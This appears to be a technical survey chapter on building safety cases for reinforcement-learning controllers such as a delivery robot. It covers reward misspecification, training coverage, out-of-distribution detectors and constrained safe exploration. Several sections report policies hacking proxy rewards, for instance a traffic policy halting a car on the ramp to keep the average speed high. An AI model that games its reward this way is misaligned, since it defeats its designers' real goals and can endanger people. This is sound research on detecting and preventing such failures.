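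For any true reward and any finite list of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, some useful proxy ranks the list differently but never reverses the true order. This does not guarantee that a developer's own reward is such a proxy. For a short list of trained candidates, however, developers can check their reward directly by measuring each candidate's return and collision rate, and looking for pairs in which the candidate with the higher return also crashes more.

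Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is demanding. It counts any reversed pair, including pairs that training would never reach, and a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. Their theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions, which excludes continuous wheel speeds. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a more practical threshold. It starts with a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This suits a safety case that already compares the controller with an existing system, although developers still need a way to measure the true reward.

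### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

A reward function that worked for one controller may fail for a more capable one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each flawed reward, the researchers trained policies whose number of network parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task, and then scored the policies on the true reward.

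In five of the nine cases, larger networks did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size, a change the team calls a phase transition. In one traffic task, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the highway and slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

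Factors other than size also affected the true score. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true score but left the proxy score about the same. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it.

Four of the nine rewards caused no drop in the true score, so the results do not show that every flaw becomes dangerous. The fifth harmful case, insulin dosing, is weak evidence about safety because the true reward was the patient's expected cost. The larger networks reduced the medical risk but used more insulin.

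The sudden drops are the main difficulty for a safety argument because they are hard to predict from a trend across small networks. Correlation between the proxy and true rewards is little help either, since it was positive in most of the tasks, even where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. The best result was 88.9%, but each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, and chance is 50%. Developers who enlarge the network, train for longer or allow finer commands therefore have another reason to rerun the test missions, even if the reward function is unchanged.

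### Remedies and their limits

Developers can derive reward terms from a hazard analysis by asking, for each hazard the controller could cause, which part of the reward discourages it. For example, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) suggests a penalty on touchdown speed if tests show that wind upsets a drone's landings. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also lists extra reward terms among its safety requirements, but mainly to help training when rewards are rare.

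Researchers disagree about whether reward terms should describe only outcomes or also the behaviour that leads to them. Knox and colleagues recommend only outcomes. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed also rewarded behaviour, which can discourage good driving. For example, a reward for staying in the centre of the lane can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably at the roadside. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that penalising only collisions ignores the risky actions that precede them. Its reward function includes risk and ranks driving objectives in a hierarchy. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, it reduced collisions by an average of 21% compared with baseline rewards.

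The two positions are compatible if developers keep the reward terms for behaviour separate, use them to speed up learning and judge the result by outcomes. Some methods guarantee that extra terms leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee in the eight papers with extra terms that they studied closely.

A constrained MDP separates cost from reward, so it can include SR3 directly, with a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.1. Nobody then has to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. This removes the weighting fault but not the other two. If Sisask and colleagues had used a separate cost for touching the red line, the car could still have driven around it.

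Some developers train a model to predict which behaviour people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers should use them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate it before deployment.

Language models can also write reward code, which people can at least read. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how one such method, Eureka, found a reward for a four-legged robot in simulation, but the resulting policy made no forward progress on the real robot, a Unitree Go1. Training had not varied physical conditions such as friction, and the language model had received no safety instruction. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the collision penalty from a driving reward and relied on a model that interprets camera images. Its policy had the fewest extreme collisions of the methods compared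 in that setting, which is encouraging but far from enough to show that a learned reward can replace a penalty.

People can also correct a reward after seeing the behavior it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it offers little reassurance if that policy is unsafe.

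With Imrie and colleagues' method, developers train policies on different reward functions, then choose among them by how well each meets the safety requirements in testing, not by reward.

Choosing the policy with the best test result biases that result upwards. Suppose that five candidates each have a true arrival rate of 58.5%, which fails SR1, and that developers test each on 1,000 missions. The best of the five will on average show about 60.3%, an apparent pass. Adjusting the reward after each disappointing result adds to the bias. Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Because of this bias, the chosen policy needs new test missions, which AMLAS-RL provides by giving the final check to an independent verification team.

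Developers should report the return as well as direct measures such as collision rate, because together they help locate a fault. When collisions are frequent, a high return points to the reward function, while a low return may just mean that training went badly. Only three of the eight papers mentioned above reported the return.

Direct measures can mislead too. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was small. The average stayed at 0.06–0.07 radians while the hip of the lifting leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59°), because the average included the smaller errors of nine other joints and the quiet parts of the movement. In another test, he pushed all the simulated robots at the same point in their stride. A 0.5 m/s push knocked over 88% of them, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%. Adding more robots would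 not have corrected this result. When he pushed them at random moments, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected.

### What the safety case should claim

A safety case should not claim that the reward function is correct. Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that such a claim would rarely be true, and what harms people is the policy's behaviour. These narrower claims are easier to support:

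- The installed policy meets each safety requirement on direct measures of behaviour, in missions that nobody used to design the reward or choose the policy.
- Each hazard assigned to the controller has a reward term, a separate constraint or a protection elsewhere in the system, and the safety case identifies which.
- The developers know the break-even point for each serious hazard across the operational domain, and can justify any that is more lenient than the requirement.
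- The training code matches the documented formula, including signs, units and weights.
- The developers looked for ways to game the reward, and the development log records what they found and changed.

The claim about the installed policy matters most. If the evidence for it were complete, the other claims would add little, since a policy trained on a poor reward can still be safe. But testing covers a limited number of missions, and a gap in the reward is a good guide to where testers should look. A tester who knows that the delivery vehicle's reward has no energy term will try long routes, and one who sees that a penalty depends on touching a line will check whether the vehicle can get around the line.

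## How can developers show that training covered enough situations?

Coverage is the extent to which training or testing has exercised the operational domain and the states a policy can reach in it. The data a controller collects depend on its policy, so some of the evidence about coverage exists only after training.

### What has to be covered

| What varies | Example for the delivery vehicle | What determines it |
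|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Floor surface, number of obstacles | The declared operational domain |
| Initial states | Positions of the vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle | Simulator settings |
| Disturbances | A passer-by bumps the vehicle | Simulator settings |
| Physical parameters | Wheel wear, weight of the goods | Simulator settings |
| States reached during a run | Passing close to the obstacle at full speed | The policy, together with all of the above |

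The training plan that Imrie and colleagues describe varies only the initial positions. A real delivery robot would need the other rows as well.

Before training, developers can list most of the situations it must cover. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, specify a range and a distribution for each operating parameter, then use them to judge whether a data set is complete and representative. They tried the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which neural networks compress a precalculated table of advice. Because the table already gives the correct outputs, a list of input ranges describes nearly everything the networks must learn.

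This is not enough for a controller trained by RL, because the policy helps to choose its own inputs. Let $\theta$ stand for the physical parameters and operating conditions of an episode. The probability of a particular run $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) = p(\theta)\, p(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta).$$

Developers choose $p(\theta)$ and $p(s_0)$, and the simulator supplies $P$. But the policy $\pi$ also affects every step, and it depends on the reward. If the developers halve the penalty for unsafe zones, the vehicle may cut through them and approach the obstacle from angles it rarely tried before. Developers can therefore set a coverage target in advance, but they can only measure after training whether it was met.

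Even then, the states that training visited are not the ones the finished policy will visit, since earlier versions of the policy collected most of the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a 10-by-10 grid, on which a policy that moves at random collects 5,000 episodes and a learner uses them to produce a better policy. To see how much the data reveal about the new policy, one weights each sample by $w_i$, which is how much more often the new policy would visit that state and action than the random one did. The effective sample size is then

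$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the 5,000 episodes had an effective sample size of only about 100 at the worst time step. Another 200 episodes, collected by running the new policy with some random actions, raised it to 312.

The data a policy collects for its own training can also become narrower over time. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a known failure of repeated self-training, in which a robot keeps collecting data from starting positions it has already mastered. To check for this, the researchers reduced the starting states from which the policy succeeded to a few dimensions and measured the area they enclosed. The area grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds, so their method avoided the problem. Other developers could easily use the same check, though the enclosed area can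 contain gaps where the policy has not succeeded.

### How often a rare condition turns up

If a condition arises in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent episodes is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Suppose an oil spill lies on the route in one of every 10,000 episodes. Imrie and colleagues planned to begin with 500 training episodes, which would have a 4.9% chance of including a spill. Developers would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. A fleet that ran 100 missions a day would meet a spill about once every 100 days.

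One encounter is also unlikely to teach the policy much. To be 95% sure of at least ten encounters, the developers would need about 157,000 episodes. If the vehicle crashed on every spill and lost 10 points each time, its average return would fall by only 0.001 points, so training would do little to correct the fault. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) separates states that a policy never explored from states that it encountered but did not learn enough about. The paper adds a third source of unfamiliar states, a change in the environment after training, which more training in the old environment would not reveal.

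Rare conditions can be combinations of ordinary ones. If 1% of missions involve a badly worn wheel and 1% start right beside the obstacle, and the two are independent, one mission in 10,000 has both. Starting beside the obstacle is a real weakness of the delivery vehicle, which failed to meet SR1 and SR2 when the verification team started it 0.2–0.3 metres away. In an area 4 metres square, random placement would start only about five of 500 episodes at that distance. The vehicle also passes that close to the obstacle on other missions, but only at the speeds and headings its policy produces.

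Developers can make a known rare condition common in training. If an oil spill normally occurs in one episode in 10,000 and the simulator raises this to one in 100, the chance of seeing at least one spill in 500 episodes rises from 4.9% to 99.3%. Test results from this simulator need correcting because spills are 100 times too frequent. If the collision rate is $c_1$ on spills and $c_0$ elsewhere, the expected rate in service is $0.0001\,c_1 + 0.9999\,c_0$. The safety case should report $c_1$ separately, because even a 100% collision rate on spills would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

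Developers have to think of a situation, such as an oil spill, before they can deliberately train for it. Senczyszyn and colleagues use hazard analysis to identify scenarios that could lead to a loss, change the training to counter them, and repeat the analysis on the result until the remaining scenarios are acceptable for the mission.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation, a common way to widen training, works as follows:

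1. The developers list physical parameters such as mass and friction, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value of every parameter from its range.
3. The policy runs the episode under those values, usually without being told what they are.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy on episodes from many different draws.

The policy thereby learns to maximise its average return over the whole distribution:

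$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid \theta]\,\big].$$

Training on a wider range of conditions can lower performance on the ordinary machine, because a policy that cannot distinguish a worn wheel from a new one must use wheel speeds that work tolerably for both.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how wide the randomisation ranges should be. They trained three widely used RL algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, both without randomisation and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges. The narrowest set multiplied each body's mass by 0.85–1.15 and the widest by 0.5–1.8, with similar changes to damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. They then tested the policies, without further training,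 on 15 machines close to the original and 15 that differed from it more.

Training with narrow ranges of randomisation often worked better than training with none, but widening the ranges further could undo the gain. The two widest sets of ranges covered all the more unusual test machines, yet they did not consistently beat narrower sets that covered only some or none of them. In one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, controllers trained on the narrowest ranges did well on machines entirely outside those ranges.

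This happens partly because wide ranges spread the training thinly. If the simulator draws the five parameters independently, only about one episode in 600 under the widest ranges has all five values within the narrowest ones. The widest ranges include the ordinary machine, but episodes resembling it make up a tiny share of the training. Hamed and colleagues tested only in simulation. They also reported only the best of several training runs, which may hide how often wide ranges make training fail.

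A curriculum avoids some of this difficulty by starting with easy conditions and adding harder ones. In automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, training starts with a single value for each parameter. The program regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs. It widens the range at that edge if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if performance is below a lower one. The final ranges are stronger evidence for a safety case than fixed ranges, because the policy had to perform well at each edge before the range widened. But developers cannot know in advance how wide the ranges will become, and testing one parameter at its edge may miss the worst combination of several.

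Adversarial methods search for difficult conditions instead of drawing them at random. In robust adversarial RL (RARL), a second policy $\nu$ applies disturbing forces to the machine and earns reward when the controller does badly:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[G_0].$$

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) alternates between training the controller and training an adversary that disturbs it. The controller sees many difficult disturbances but may neglect ordinary ones. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared RARL and other methods with plain domain randomisation in five environments. RARL had the second-largest gain in coverage in three of them, but it consistently lost the most coverage that domain randomisation had achieved.

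An adversary may also choose conditions that no controller could survive, from which the policy learns nothing. One remedy is to search for conditions with high regret, where a second learner does much better than the policy being trained. If both fail in a condition, the regret is low and the search moves on. Developers must still address that condition in the safety case, either by excluding it from the operational domain or by assigning it to another safeguard.

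### Measuring coverage

For a controller with continuous sensor readings, the simplest measure divides the range of each reading into bins and calculates the share of bin combinations, or cells, that the policy has visited. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) uses a grid of this kind to compare testing tools. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of readings. With only two bins for each of the delivery vehicle's 48 readings, there are $2^{48}$ cells, about 280 trillion. The 500 planned training episodes contain at most 250,000 steps, so they could reach fewer than one cell in a billion. Many of the other cells are physically impossible, but nobody knows how many.

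A more practical measure counts combinations of only a few readings at a time. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists criteria for single readings, pairs and larger groups, and also for the edges of the state space and combinations of state and action. With ten bins per reading, the vehicle has 480 single cells and 112,800 pairs, which 250,000 steps could in principle fill. They could even fill the roughly 17 million triples, because each step fills one cell for every group of three readings. But a single group of six readings has a million cells, more than the number of steps. Developers can apply the same method to the simulator's settings, where a pair might be a worn wheel and a start beside the obstacle. Full coverage of pairs can still miss hazards that need three conditions to coincide.

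The number of episodes is a poor substitute for these measures. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set of 2,500 test cases for the video game Space Invaders that had only about 2.3 distinct observations per case. Another way of selecting cases gave 30.7 per case.

A coverage percentage also doesn't show where the gaps are. One newer metric uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each sample and adds the bumps up, so a low total marks a sparsely sampled region. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that this metric shows promise for large problems and can locate poorly covered regions. Developers can then add training episodes in those regions.

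Other recent metrics count what the policy can do instead of what it has seen. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on humanoid robots that imitate recorded movements, defines coverage as

$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(\pi, \tau_m),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the policy reproduces training movement $\tau_m$ successfully and 0 otherwise. The movements that score 0 form a list for further training, once the developers have set aside those that are physically impossible or come from faulty recordings. This suits a safety case better than a count of visits, because a policy that visited a state a thousand times and crashed each time would have covered it by a visit count.

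All these figures describe the simulator. If it does not model wheels slipping on a wet floor, no setting of its parameters can cover that hazard, and the coverage figures will not reflect the omission. The simulator may also produce events that could not happen in reality. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing self-driving systems in simulation, therefore reports coverage together with the share of selected failures that are valid. If 30 of 40 selected failures are artefacts of the simulator, that share is 0.25, regardless of coverage. Developers can also measure the real machine's mass, friction and motor strength, and show that the values lie within the ranges used in training. Hamed and colleagues' results suggest that this is reassuring but not sufficient.

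### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

There is little direct evidence that broader training coverage makes controllers safer. Hamed and colleagues came closest to testing this for physical control, but they measured return rather than safety failures, and found no consistent relationship between coverage and return.

Two studies of simulated epidemics measured the share of states that RL algorithms visited in training. *Neetyabhas* (2026) claims that higher coverage leads to better performance, but reports similar average rewards for all its algorithms. In one experiment in *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the algorithm with the highest coverage, 68.7%, did not earn the highest average reward. Neither study is about controlling a machine, and average reward is a weak guide to safety.

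Coverage metrics for ordinary neural networks have been studied more extensively, but the results are no more encouraging. Many of these metrics measure which parts of the network a test activates. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that such metrics rarely correlated significantly with the number of faults a test set exposed. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise a leading newer metric for violating basic principles, such as that adding tests should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter.

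Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. An empty region shows developers the conditions under which nobody has evidence about the controller, and they can act on that. A full grid shows only that training reached every region at least once. Developers can use coverage to defend their choice of test conditions in a safety case, but they still need to measure failure rates under those conditions.

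### Detecting unfamiliar states in service

Training will always miss some situations, so developers may add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which raises an alarm when the controller meets a situation unlike those in its training. The detector is useful only with a fallback, such as stopping the vehicle, that is safe in the situation that triggered the alarm.

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The simplest compared the current state $s_t$ with the nearest recorded training state $s_i$. Another learned to predict sequences of states, and the third learned a model $\hat f$ of how each action changes the state. The nearest-state and action-model detectors computed the scores

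$$d_{\text{state}} = \min_i \lVert s_t - s_i \rVert, \qquad d_{\text{model}} = \lVert \hat f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

and raised an alarm when the score exceeded a threshold. The team set the threshold so that 99% of normal data fell below it.

In the normal environment, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box dangerously, meaning onto the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table. The team then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They replayed each episode that contained a dangerous drop, freezing the arm earlier and earlier, to find the last moment when stopping would have prevented the drop. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that moment. The last two columns of the table show results for the action-model detector, which had the best average results.

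| Change | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Preventable by stopping the arm | Timely alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving at constant speed | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

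On average, the three detectors gave a timely alarm for 52–65% of the drops and had false-alarm rates of 81–85%. Their average AUROC, the measure machine-learning researchers usually report, was about 0.9, which looks excellent. It means that a random step from a changed environment scored higher than a random normal step about 90% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure whether the alarm comes early enough or whether the unfamiliar situation is dangerous. With the heavy box, the policy succeeded in 82 episodes and dropped the box in 30, so at least 12 episodes contained both a success and a drop. Most of the heavy-box episodes were unfamiliar but not dangerous.

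The heavy box also shows why some dangers are hard to detect in time. The readings include the box's position and movement but not its weight, so the box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. To prevent a drop, the arm had to stop about 19 steps beforehand on average. The nearest-state detector gave a timely alarm for only 10% of these drops, but for 92% of drops where the box started near the table's edge, because that starting position was unusual. Developers therefore have to choose a detector based on the changes they expect, and it may miss changes they don't expect.

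False alarms can also make a system less safe. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each normal step, independently of the others, and the vehicle abandons its mission at the first alarm. A typical successful mission takes 89 steps, so 59% of such missions would end early and the vehicle could no longer meet SR1. Real alarms tend to cluster, so fewer missions would be affected, but the developers would have to count how many. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that frequent false alarms train operators to ignore them.

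Later work improves the detectors more than it solves these problems. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average readings and a measure of similarity to the training data. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competitors and needed about 600 times less computation, which matters on a small onboard computer. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) found that leading detectors missed disturbances that are correlated over time, such as a drifting sensor error. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* tested a score that compares the probability of a change of state with that of its reverse. The score had no advantage over the simpler forward prediction, which was faster and in one respect more accurate.

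*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) presents a detector with a guaranteed rate of catching unfamiliar situations. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold by ranking errors on held-out data. A safety case could cite that rate, but it covers unfamiliar situations rather than dangerous ones. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin and Dutta (2025) predict danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the machine's path and raises an alarm if the forecast violates a safety requirement, adjusting its error margin as conditions change. In two case studies of small racing cars and obstacles, it caught most violations in time with a smaller loss of precision. This addresses Haider and colleagues' main complaint, provided that the forecasts remain usable in conditions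 nobody foresaw.

Reviewers should ask for such measurements, not just confirmation that a detector exists. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) asked three practitioners whether their systems could detect states outside the training domain. One named a specific statistical distance, and another named an algorithm for detecting an adversary. All three answers received a tick, although the third practitioner admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that some anomaly detection was already on board.

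Even an imperfect detector can help fill gaps in coverage if the machine records the readings around each alarm. A fleet running 100 missions a day would encounter the oil spill three or four times a year, though 500 training episodes would probably miss it. Developers can recreate the recorded situations in the simulator, vary them, retrain the policy and measure coverage again.

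## Can a controller explore safely while it learns?

When developers retrain a policy on an oil spill that a vehicle encountered in service, the policy has to explore again, and the danger depends on where it explores.

Exploration in a simulator puts nobody at risk, and a crash wastes only computing time. Exploration on hardware before release can damage the machine and injure the staff who work beside it or retrieve it. Exploration in service can also harm customers and passers-by, who haven't agreed to take part in an experiment and may not know one is under way.

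If a physical copy of the delivery vehicle trained for the planned 500 episodes and collided as often as the finished policy did in tests (7.56%), staff would have to recover it about 38 times. Imrie and colleagues allow for extra training on the physical system and ask that the training data be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but none of these properties concerns harm done while collecting the data. SR1 to SR3 describe finished missions, so developers would have to write separate safety requirements for training.

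### A limit on average cost

Most research on safe exploration uses the constrained MDP, in which a policy must keep its expected total cost within a limit $d$. Researchers usually discount this cost as they do rewards:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

A machine with several hazards can have several costs, each with its own limit.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained Markov decision processes as the standard way to state safety requirements for reinforcement learning.

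Because the limit applies to an average, one episode can go far beyond it. A common limit in benchmarks is 25, which a policy meets if nine episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 250. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, calls a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A policy could therefore pass with a cost of 250 in twelve episodes and 0 in the rest.

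The average number of time steps a vehicle spends in unsafe zones is weak evidence that it meets SR2, which limits that time to 20 steps. An average of about 1 or less would guarantee that at most 5% of missions exceed the limit. The trained vehicle averaged about 16, which is too high to guarantee this.

SR3 fits better because, with a cost of 1 per collision, the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. This is no longer true when the cost is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 89 counts as 0.41, so a policy whose collisions all came that late could collide on 24% of missions and still meet a discounted limit of 0.1. Developers who train with a discounted cost should also check the undiscounted cost.

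Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives to limiting expected cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a given value. Another constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. If nine episodes cost 0 and one costs 250, that average is 250. Tomilin and colleagues test only the limit on expected cost, which they describe as the most widely adopted formulation.

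### How training adjusts the penalty

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. It looks for a solution of

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The training program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then updates the price according to how far the policy was from the limit:

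$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

In OpenAI's self-driving car example, quoted by VentureBeat (2019), developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty for a collision until the car meets that rate.

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is $d = 25$ and the step size is $\alpha = 0.01$. A policy that averages a cost of 125 raises $\lambda$ by 1, and one that averages 0 lowers it by 0.25, so four rounds at zero cost cancel one round at 125. Cost can therefore swing above and below the limit for some time. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that only the policy at the end of successful training is guaranteed to meet the limit.

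In one example, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay inside a narrower area. It roughly met its safety limit for about 350 rounds of training, mainly because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, its violations increased faster than the penalty weight $\lambda$ on them. Starting with a very high weight, $\lambda = 1{,}000$, kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. A high starting weight would not have solved the four-legged robot's problem, because the weight may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a new and dangerous skill.

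### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Before each update, it uses runs of the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the cost of a new one. The update is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A^C_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

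The states come from runs of the old policy and the actions from the new one. $A^C$ is the advantage calculated for cost instead of reward, and $\bar D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average. The limit $\delta$ keeps each update small because the prediction is reliable only for a policy close to the old one.

Even an exact solution can exceed the limit. The worst case is

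$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, which means that one action adds at most one unsafe step. The bound then permits a cost 1,400 above the limit. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a whole run can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty. To bring the permitted excess down to 1, developers would have to reduce $\delta$ to about five billionths, and training would hardly move.

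The theorem also assumes that the update has a solution within the limit, that the training program finds it exactly, and that the program uses exact expected values instead of estimates from a sample of runs. In practice CPO approximates all of this. If an update takes the policy over the limit and the program finds no permitted way back, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues add a margin by assigning a cost to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as well as to being in one.

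In the paper's simulated tasks, CPO stayed close to the limit throughout training and usually did so better than a Lagrangian method. Those experiments are evidence that the approximate algorithm is useful, but they do not extend the theorem to it. A safety case that cites the theorem would have to show that the theorem's conditions hold.

### Expanding a known safe region

Another approach starts from a small region where the machine is known to be safe and enlarges it as measurements accumulate. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues did this for a fixed controller in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues extended the idea to a policy that changes during learning in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017).

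The method depends on a Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. If

$$v\big(f(s, \pi(s))\big) < v(s) \quad \text{for every state other than the goal with } v(s) \le c,$$

then each step takes the machine downhill, and a machine that starts in the region $v(s) \le c$ never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal.

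Nobody knows $f$ exactly, so the learner builds a statistical model, a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. It then checks the condition pessimistically on a grid of states:

$$v(\mu(s,a)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a) < v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the width of the error margin, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and the constants $L_v$ and $L_{\Delta v}$ limit how fast the quantities can change between one point and the next. Learning proceeds as follows:

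1. Start with a policy that is safe in a small region.
2. Improve the policy, and find the largest $c$ for which the check succeeds at every grid point in the region.
3. Among the actions that keep the machine in that region even on a pessimistic prediction, choose the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. Drive the machine there with the current policy, take the action and record the result.
5. Update the model and return to step 2.

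Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that no experiment takes the machine out of its true safe region is at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small chance of failure. This guarantee covers all the experiments together, so it is much stronger than a limit on the average safety penalty.

The method also relies on strong assumptions. The developers need a safe starting policy and a Lyapunov function. They also need a bound on how irregular the errors in their initial physical model can be, because the error margin depends on that bound. The machine must always respond the same way to the same action in the same state, its response must change smoothly, and its sensors must measure the complete state.

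Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. They replaced the theoretical error margin, which was too cautious for efficient learning, with a fixed $\beta = 2$. With this value, the check holds with high probability for each state separately but not for all states together, so the theorem's full guarantee does not apply to the experiment.

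Checking a grid is practical for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, but the delivery vehicle's 48 readings would require far too many grid points. The vehicle also violates several of the method's assumptions, since its readings don't include everything that affects what happens next and a passer-by can move its obstacle. Under this method, a vehicle is safe if it returns to a goal state, even if it hits somebody on the way.

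### Violations during training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. This includes unsafe steps throughout training, not just those of the final policy.

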